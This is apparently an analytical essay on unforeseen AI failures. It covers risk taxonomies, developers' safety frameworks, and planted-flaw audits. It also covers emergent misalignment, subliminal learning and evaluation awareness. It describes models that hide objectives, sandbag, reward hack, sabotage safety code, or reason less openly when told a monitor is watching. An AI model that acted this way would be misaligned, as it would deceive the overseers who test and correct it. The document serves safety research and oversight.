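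The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner. In 1954, two Comets broke up in the air, killing 56 people. The company had tested a section of the cabin for metal fatigue, and it had survived the equivalent of about 18,000 flights. The two aircraft had made only about 1,300 and 900. Investigators put a complete Comet in a tank and repeatedly pressurised it with water until the cabin split. They also found that the earlier test had been misleading because engineers had previously exposed the same section to very high pressure, which had stretched the metal at its weakest points and made it more resistant to fatigue. De Havilland had thought of fatigue but not of this effect, so the Comet is closer to a truly unimagined failure than Challenger or the Nimrod. Other manufacturers used the findings in their own designs.

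If this reading is right, developers of a new technology should release it carefully, watch for failures and correct them, because trying to anticipate every failure would be expensive and still miss some. The argument is strong when failures resemble those of the Comet. The crashes killed the people on board but no one else, and airlines could ground the aircraft while investigators examined the wreckage.

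Even when all of these conditions hold, learning can be too slow. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after faulty sensor data caused its software to push the nose down repeatedly. US regulators estimated soon afterwards that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but they let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second aircraft crashed five months after the first, and the two crashes killed 346 people in total.

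Aviation can learn from accidents mainly because society survives each one and can act on what it learns. Many AI failures also meet this condition. If a coding agent deletes a customer's project, the developer can study the logs and withdraw the agent. But an AI failure that killed a large part of the population, or left people unable to shut the system down, would not allow a second attempt. Aviation has never had a failure of that kind, so its record cannot show how well learning from accidents would work where such a failure is possible.

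## What AI risk taxonomies and developers' frameworks cover

Frontier AI lacks the decades of accident reports that aviation has, so its developers depend more on lists of what might go wrong. Researchers have published dozens of these lists, and the leading companies have each chosen a few severe risks to track. Comparing the lists can identify risks that some include and others omit, but not risks missing from all of them.

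### How researchers make a risk taxonomy

A risk taxonomy sorts risks into categories, such as privacy or weapons. The largest collection of these taxonomies is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a public database built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The figures below come from the March 2026 version.

The researchers searched for documents that proposed a broad classification of AI risks and found 17,288 candidates. Software predicted from their choices which ones were likely to be relevant, and they stopped after screening 7,945. They read 91 in full and kept 43. By December 2025, experts had recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified, for a total of 74.

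They then copied out every risk category in the documents, which gave 1,725 entries. To sort these, they started with an existing taxonomy and revised its categories until the entries fit. The result has seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains, such as fraud and scams. A second taxonomy sorts the same entries by cause: whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release.

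The documents cover an average of only 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. More than three quarters discuss failures and limitations of AI systems, but only 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. Of the entries, 62% concern harm after release and 13% concern harm before release.

The average is low partly because some documents have a narrow scope, and a paper about language models need not discuss every social effect of AI. But a developer who starts from a single document could miss many risks. In the running example, other companies' agents obey the notes that a coding agent leaves in shared code. That hazard belongs in the multi-agent subdomain, which about 93% of the 74 documents don't cover, so a developer who picked one at random would probably not be led to consider it.

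### Why combining the lists does not complete them

The 24 subdomains come from the documents themselves, so an average of 8 means that a typical document covers a third of the subjects found across all 74. The average doesn't measure coverage of all existing risks, because a danger missing from every document would not lower any document's score.

The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, in August 2024, had 777 entries from 43 documents, grouped into 23 subdomains. The researchers later added a subdomain for multi-agent risks. *Repository Update* (2025) reports nine new documents and about 200 new risk categories, roughly 12% of the documents and 12% of the entries. Many entries restate familiar risks in different words, so these are not 200 newly discovered dangers. But the new documents still added about as many entries per document as the earlier ones had.

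People who write AI risk taxonomies read each other's work, so 50 documents that mention bias may all have copied it from one influential paper. The overlap between the lists would then make the estimated number of missing risks too low, as happens when two hazard teams share a background.

Selecting documents also leaves out some unusual risks. Slattery and colleagues excluded non-English documents and those about a single industry or kind of risk. This was reasonable for a study of general classifications, but specialised papers are often the first to describe a new failure. For example, the study would have excluded a paper about agents obeying comments in code.

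The repository's classification by cause is complete by definition because it includes an "other" option, but a developer cannot test for "other" or build a safeguard against it. More specific categories are more useful but also more likely to leave something out. Slattery and colleagues suggest using their 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. This seems a good use for them, because even a vague heading such as "multi-agent risks" might lead someone to ask who reads the agent's notes.

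### What companies and lawmakers have chosen to cover

Developers' safety frameworks are much narrower than the repository because they deal only with the most severe harms. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act. A risk that the companies overlooked could therefore also be missing from the laws that regulate them.

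The table compares three company frameworks with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Anthropic entry describes the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2. The other two describe OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

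| Document | Severe risks named | Procedure for finding others | Acceptable residual risk | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Must publish its criteria for choosing risks, but sets out no search method | No level stated; must explain whether benefits justify the risks | Reports cover the riskiest internal models; company plans to log and check AI development |
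| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | General assessment using research and outside advice | No number; safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Safeguards during development at the highest threshold; covers major internal agents |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; some forms of misalignment | Promises systematic risk identification | No number | Reviews before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
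| EU Code | Weapons of mass destruction; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Developers must look for further risks and run open-ended tests | Developers set and justify their own criteria, with a safety margin | Covers development; lawyers debate its reach over models kept in-house |
| SB 53 | Help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised AI; AI evading control | None required | No level stated; developers set thresholds | Large developers must explain how they manage risks from internal use; few direct rules on training |

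All five documents name chemical and biological weapons, but they differ on other risks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds odd. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, and the company handles other concerns elsewhere, for instance through its rules for users. Each company's list depends on its judgement about which dangers are severe enough and ready to test, as well as on the evidence about AI.

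OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either too sudden or too permanent to put right afterwards. These criteria are a sensible way to decide which testing to fund. But nobody can measure a risk they have not thought of, so a framework built on tracked risks needs some other protection against unforeseen ones.

The EU Code has the most explicit procedure for finding risks beyond the four it names. Besides assessing those four, a developer must list other possible risks, drawing on information about its own model and similar ones. It must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and set a safety margin that allows for the limits of the assessment. These provisions go further than those in the other four documents, although the developer still decides how hard to search and how large the margin should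 be.

### What "foreseeable" leaves out

Legal duties usually extend only to harms that someone could have foreseen. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the table.

Suppose the coding agent's bad shortcut spreads through dozens of firms and causes $2 billion in damage. The agent has not helped anyone build a weapon, committed a crime or escaped control, so the damage probably falls outside the definition even if the developer foresaw it. The law's list can therefore omit dangers that people foresaw as well as ones they didn't, and better foresight would help only with the latter.

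The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. Because of the word "actual", a harm that nobody could have predicted falls within the definition once it has happened. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk of it happening again. Aviation learns from crashes in a similar way, and both approaches are weak if the first failure is catastrophic.

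Developers' main remaining duty for harms that nobody foresaw is to report them. SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about a critical safety incident, generally within 15 days, even if they had no reason to expect it. One example is a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The rule helps other developers, and perhaps people who would otherwise be harmed later, but it does not require anyone to prepare for unknown failures.

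Ordinary negligence law can reach further because courts often ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact sequence of events was. In a 1963 British case, workers left a manhole in Edinburgh unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, although the explosion was not. But in an Australian case two years earlier, a ship's operators spilled oil in Sydney Harbour, and it caught fire and destroyed a wharf. The Privy Council did not hold them liable for the fire because the trial judge had found that they could not have known the oil would burn on water.

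Whether a harm counts as foreseeable therefore depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. In the case of the coding agent, "damage to other companies' software" was foreseeable, but "damage from agents obeying notes written by another agent" may not have been. Whether a taxonomy looks complete likewise depends on how broad its categories are.

Product liability can be stricter. EU rules due to apply from December 9, 2026 treat software as a product and can make its maker liable without proof of negligence. The maker can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. In 1997, the European Court of Justice ruled under the earlier version of these rules that this means the most advanced accessible knowledge, not just what the maker knew. This defence would therefore be weak for a developer who overlooked a published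 university paper, but it might succeed if no accessible research could have revealed the problem.

Foreseeability also affects how willing companies are to record hazards. An engineer who adds a hazard to the list creates evidence that the company foresaw it, which could hurt the company in court if nobody acts on it. Courts partly correct for this by considering what the company should have known, but a lawyer could still prefer that the company list fewer hazards.

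### Mines that nobody can detect

Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) make the most direct criticism of the company frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. They compare frontier development to walking into a minefield, where a sensible person would avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and take precautions against those they still cannot detect. In their view, the frameworks make some attempt to avoid detectable dangers, do less to improve detection, and almost entirely neglect precautions against dangers that remain undetected.

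Collman and colleagues reviewed documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all now old. Google DeepMind set its thresholds by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, and OpenAI looked for scenarios it could "reasonably envision". OpenAI also promised to search for unknown unknowns. Collman and colleagues welcome this promise but consider it insufficient, because a danger can cause harm before OpenAI finds it.

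They also object to the idea that each harm requires a minimal set of abilities. A model might help create a dangerous pathogen because it has an expert's practical knowledge of biology, because it can learn any skill quickly, or because it is good at planning and delegating. A developer who tests only for the first could miss the other two. This objection is strong because it applies even to harms that everyone considers a top priority.

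Their comparison with cybersecurity is less convincing. They argue that when a system is very good at exploiting weaknesses, securing 99% of them may stop only 1% of attacks. That would be true of a capable and determined opponent who can search for the remaining gap. But for accidental failures, such as an agent misreading a file name, covering 99% of the possibilities may well prevent most of the harm. How much the gaps matter therefore depends on whether AI systems will look for them, which is disputed.

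Collman and colleagues ask each developer to publish the largest residual risk it will accept and an estimate of the total risk it is creating, including from unknown unknowns. They also ask it to estimate how often its tests miss dangerous abilities and how reliable its safeguards are, and to explain how it arrived at the numbers. They say a developer should stop if the total risk is too high.

### What later revisions changed

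Anthropic's policy has changed the most since the criticism, and some of the changes address it. In the version that Collman and colleagues reviewed, Anthropic treated an AI system working against its operators as a future risk. In the 2026 policy, it lists this among the main threats and recognises that models used only inside the company could cause it, for example by interfering with the training of their successors. Google DeepMind also gave more attention to internal use in its 2025 revision.

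Every three to six months, Anthropic must now publish a report that gives the risk remaining from each threat after safeguards, an overall assessment, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risk. When the company introduced the requirement in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described these reports as quantifying risk. The August report divides the expected harm from misaligned models into three parts:

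expected harm = harm through listed pathways + harm through unlisted pathways + harm from deliberate tampering.

The listed pathways are eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as copying itself to outside computers or poisoning the training data of later models. For each kind of misalignment that might lead to such harm, the company multiplies the likelihood of the misalignment by the amount of harm it would do and by the share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent.

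Giving unlisted pathways their own term is progress because it shows readers that the company has not implicitly assumed their risk is zero. But the conclusions are mostly words such as "low" and "very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unlisted pathways under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". A post on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, finds the argument unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that the company tried its best to think of pathways.

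Mowshowitz objects more specifically that the people who designed Anthropic's safeguards knew the eight pathways it examined. Anthropic has reasons to think that each pathway is unlikely or that it would catch the problem in time, but these reasons are weak evidence about pathways the designers did not know. A company could get better evidence by keeping a few pathways secret from the safeguards team and checking whether its defences stop them. The result would be evidence about the team's blind spots, but not about pathways that nobody in the company could imagine.

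He also points out that the report's threat model covers deliberate harm by a model but not careless code or honest mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Mowshowitz thinks most of the harm in and around the break-in was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. If that is right, a serious failure can fit neither of two well-studied categories, even if it is not especially hard to imagine.

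On other points, Anthropic's policy has moved away from what the critics wanted. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". That promise now depends on what competitors do, because Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It still promises to delay in some situations, including when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Overall, the policy now gives readers more information about the risk but sets a weaker limit on it.

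### Should developers put a number on total risk?

One objection to Collman and colleagues is that a number for total risk would be falsely precise. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe through the pathways it has listed, and its experts' guesses for all other pathways range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The total is then between about 1.1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, which could justify either releasing the model or abandoning it. If the developer published only the middle of that range, readers might think it knew much more than it did.

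Collman and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that a guess about the missing risks is still better than an unstated assumption that they are small. A wide range would correctly show that the developer understands little. They cite NASA as publishing such estimates, and its history supports both sides. The managers' estimate of the risk of shuttle failure before the Challenger accident was badly wrong. But because they gave a number rather than a rating such as "low", Feynman could check it against the record of earlier rockets.

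The critics also hold up the nuclear industry as a model, but it offers less support for including unknown unknowns in the total, because US regulators rely on safety margins and layers of protection to deal with them. The critics are therefore asking AI developers for something that a much more mature industry does not fully do.

Supporters of narrower commitments can also argue that such commitments are easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a company ran a test before release, limited access to a model or reported an incident within 15 days. Nobody could show that a company had broken a promise to keep total risk below 1 in 10,000 a year, because a decade without a catastrophe would be consistent with a risk hundreds of times higher. A company under commercial pressure could also lower its guess about the risk from unknown failures until the total met the limit.

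Safety commitments narrow enough for an outsider to check tend to miss new dangers. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, partly because they might miss emerging risks, and it later found specific lists of future safeguards too rigid. It now prefers to ask for a strong argument that a model is safe. But Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument, which makes this more flexible standard hard for an outsider to check.

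A developer can both publish a range for total risk and make specific commitments, and the two are useful for different purposes. A published range, with the part from unlisted risks shown separately, would show the public how much of the decision rests on judgement. It would be a poor threshold for release because the company could easily change it. Specific commitments are better for that purpose, provided that nobody treats meeting all of them as proof that the total risk is low.

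### Promises and practice

A company's practice can differ from what it promised in its framework. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain protections that include classifiers, which are automatic filters that block help with biological weapons. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the company disclosed in its August risk report that these filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company also lowered its earlier assessment of its protections. The gap became known because the company examined its own practice and published the result; comparing policies could not have revealed it. It was easy to recognise because a filter is either on or off.

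Outside reviewers can test a company's reasoning, but they usually depend on the company for information. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined this conclusion with access to some non-public material. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion. The risk may still have been very low, but a confident rating had passed Anthropic's internal checks without a good enough argument behind it.

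*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither. Reviewers who have only a report can find a weak step in its argument or a threat that the company forgot to discuss. They would need access to the company's systems and records to find out whether a filter was on, or whether a model did something that nobody had thought to report.

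## Laboratory searches for hidden flaws, and results researchers did not predict

Reviewers who find nothing wrong with a real model cannot tell whether they searched badly or there was nothing to find. Laboratory researchers can avoid this problem by training a flaw into a model and asking other people to look for it. Nobody tells the searchers what the flaw is, so for them it is close to an unknown unknown, but the researchers who planted it can check the searchers' answers.

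### Planted flaws

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. They gave a version of Claude a hidden objective: to get high scores from its reward model, the automated system that rates answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, and it also began exploiting the other five. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

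Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could search its training data and examine its internal activity, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result suggests that this kind of access matters a lot. The search was easier than a real one because the training data contained documents describing the biases that the model exploited, and a company looking for a flaw nobody has noticed is unlikely to find a description of it in its own data.

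*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reported a more discouraging result. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately did worse on tests than they could. A second team could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging. Questioning the models failed because the sandbagging ones convincingly imitated weaker models. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

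### Automated auditors

People can search each model only once, because they then know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. In 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave an agent the model from Marks's experiment, and it identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The figure rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of targets for *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, making 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.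 It made ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| A helper that made the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that made the model continue pieces of raw text | 58.0% |

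Success rates varied widely around these averages. With chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The agent had the most difficulty with models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then penalised for confessing to it. Across all the tools, it succeeded with these models 22.2% of the time.

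Repeating the search helps less than that figure suggests. If every attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, 16 attempts would find the flaw about 98% of the time. But the same agent makes every attempt and tends to search in similar ways, so if one attempt misses a flaw, the others often will too.

Some tools made the agent worse at searching. Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, has an AI system act out long scenarios with a model and score the transcripts for worrying behaviour. Its standard scenarios mostly give the model a chance to commit dramatic sabotage. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those that read the summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. A hazard list can similarly lead people to stop looking for anything not on it.

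The agent also missed flaws when it had good evidence of them. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A tool for reading the model's internal activity picked up features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, but coming up with the right hypothesis is hard.

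### What planted flaws say about unimagined ones

Tests with planted flaws measure how well one group can find a problem that another group thought of. This is worth measuring because most of the famous accidents in other industries involved a danger that somebody already knew about. A low detection rate is also a clear warning. If the best tool in AuditBench misses 42% of planted flaws, a report that it found nothing should provide little reassurance.

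A high detection rate would be weaker evidence that audits work than a low rate is that they fail. The searchers know that a flaw exists, so they keep looking until they have ten guesses, and they are not penalised for wrong ones. An auditor who made ten guesses about a sound model would raise ten false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that training a model to have one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of it, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually during ordinary training.

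More fundamentally, every planted flaw is one that a researcher could imagine and describe. Some failures also arise only from how several models interact. If the coding agent leaves helpful notes and other companies' agents obey them, an auditor could question the coding agent for weeks without finding anything wrong with it. These experiments come closest to searching for unimagined flaws as a side effect. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the oddities that Llama already had, so an auditing agent may find a real problem that nobody planted, which the scoring then counts as a wrong guess.

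Companies already rely on this kind of evidence. In its August risk report, Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour widely. It gives four arguments, based on its earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each argument on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify more confidence, as the separate arguments about the Large Hadron Collider did. But the argument from earlier models depends partly on similar tests having found no severe problem in them, so if the tests cannot detect some kinds of misalignment, at least two of the arguments are weaker.

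### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident while studying whether models can describe their own learned habits. For a paper published in 2025, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans, giving dangerous advice and praising Nazi leaders.

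The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on a larger set that they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the flaws in the code cannot fully explain it. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant quietly harming its users.

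In another version, the answers contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. A tester who did not know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues soon produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports instead of code. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and even a model with half a billion parameters showed the effect. Researchers at OpenAI traced it partly to a pattern of internal activity associated with morally bad characters in the model's training text. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the misalignment. Developers can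 now look for the internal pattern, but could not have done so before anyone knew the problem existed.

In these experiments, people chose the harmful training data. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in November 2025 that a more ordinary mistake could have a similar result. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks, where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to reward hack (get high scores by exploiting the scoring method), it also misbehaved in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it sabotaged the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training made the model behave well in chat but left much of the misbehaviour in agent tasks. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable prevented most of the other misbehaviour.

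Harmless data can have odd effects too. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it started answering unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

These findings undermine the assumption in many hazard analyses that changing one part of a model's behaviour will mainly affect that part. A developer who trained a coding agent on poor-quality code would list insecure code as a hazard and test for it, but would have no obvious reason to ask the agent whom it would invite to dinner or what it thinks of human rule.

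### Subliminal learning

AI developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, and filter the text to remove anything undesirable. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait even through text that seems unrelated to the trait.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained something other than numbers in the right format, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

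They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Almost 10% of the student's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. Language models could not reliably detect the traits by reading the number lists.

The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models, so the numbers do not contain a message that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues explain part of it with a mathematical proof. Suppose the teacher and student began with the same parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and that the teacher's have since changed by a small amount d. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where J describes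 how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its parameters change in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the training data is about. The proof covers only a single small step and does not predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps, or which traits will pass to the student most easily.

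Earlier work had hinted at this. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to copy a larger one's judgements of handwritten digits, but left out every picture of a 3. After a simple adjustment, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in a test. It had learned about them from the small probabilities that the larger network gave to "3" when it saw other digits. Most people who filtered training data did not foresee subliminal learning, but this result suggests that it may have been foreseeable.

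### Did experts expect these results?

Before announcing emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues showed AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the praise for Hitler.

Mixing real and invented results was a good way to reduce hindsight bias, because respondents did not know which had happened. But the survey was informal, and it measured surprise, which is easier to report than a probability. It may also make experts look more perceptive than they were, because they only had to judge results already on a list, whereas a developer writing a hazard analysis has to think of them. An expert who rated emergent misalignment as fairly plausible might still never have suggested testing for it.

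One famous surprise, like one famous accident, is little evidence of how often surprises happen. In a better study, experts would forecast the results of a hundred experiments before anyone ran them, and researchers would count how often something happened that no expert had mentioned. That count would give developers a basis, similar to the Good–Turing estimate, for deciding how large a safety margin to leave for unlisted failures.

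Emergent misalignment was probably foreseeable, in the sense that an available method could have revealed it earlier with reasonable effort. Finding it took one round of training and a few questions unrelated to that training, and developers had been training models on narrow tasks for years. Asking every newly trained model a wide range of questions unrelated to its training is a sensible response, although someone still has to notice which answers are strange.

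### Progress on problems with a score

AI agents are becoming good at fixing alignment failures that researchers can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that proposed training methods and data, tested them and tried again. The agents had to improve a model's results on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general abilities. They succeeded with all ten failures they worked on, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

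According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score on deception and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If the model had started with 40% honest answers, for example, the automated researchers would have raised this to 91% and the human researchers to 52%. The automated researchers reached their figure through repeated testing, so some of the difference may come from how many attempts they could make. Their best methods also worked on benchmarks they had not seen, in Petri's simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This makes it less likely that the methods only worked on particular tests.

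In an earlier project, Anthropic had agents look for better ways to train a model without correct labels. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97% of the performance that correct labels would have given. Both projects had a score that the agents could try to raise. Chen and colleagues point out that public benchmarks already exist for many alignment failures, though not for unforeseen ones.

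Judging which research is worth doing is closer to the problem of unforeseen failures, because it depends on ideas about dangers that have not appeared yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. Someone guessing at random would score 60% or more about one time in 25. Most of the other models scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best at general agent tasks.

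The human figure also needs care, because it depends on which judgments are counted. Before they discussed the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only an estimated 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only opinions that people held strongly after discussion, and to 77% when they also left out pairs with similar scores. Experts therefore agree mostly about the clearest cases. Even when they agree, they could be wrong, since nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which ones would have helped.

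*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could lead people to believe that a dangerously misaligned model is safe, even if none of the AI research agents is trying to deceive them. TASTE gives some support to this worry. If agents can fix measured failures much faster than anyone can judge what to measure next, a company's test results will improve while its list of tests stays incomplete. The fixes are still valuable, because models that deceive people less are safer. But rising scores would not show that the risk from failures outside those tests was falling as fast.

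### Models that recognise tests

All these methods, like the statistics of clean test records, assume that a model behaves roughly the same in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this assumption harder to justify.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. In December 2026, its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

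Other published figures for Anthropic's models are much lower, but they count different things.

| Model and test | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's main behavioural tests | Transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test | About 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's automated audits | Transcripts in which internal signs of awareness connected with a substantive choice | 43% |
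| Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, one AISI test | Episodes in which the model considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% |

The first figure comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which notes that awareness was most common in the scenarios that matter most, such as those where a model might resist shutdown. The second comes from cheema's (2026) LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The tests and methods were different, so the table does not show that awareness has tripled.

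The 96% also does not mean that the model concluded it was in a test 96% of the time, or that it could tell tests from real work. To judge whether it could tell them apart, researchers would need to know how often the same thought occurs in real use. If the thought occurred in 90% of real tasks, it would barely help the model distinguish them from tests. If it occurred in only 2%, it would be 48 times as common in tests, and a model could use it to behave well only when tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both how readily models distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do it.

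A model that recognises every test may still behave the same way outside them. To check, researchers have to change what the model believes and keep everything else the same. OpenAI ran a simple version of this experiment by telling agents that a monitor was watching, and according to 凤凰网科技, the agents then wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports that when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of awareness, it cooperated more with misuse, but its deceptive behaviour changed little. If that summary is accurate, awareness had made the misuse results look too good and had barely affected the deception results.

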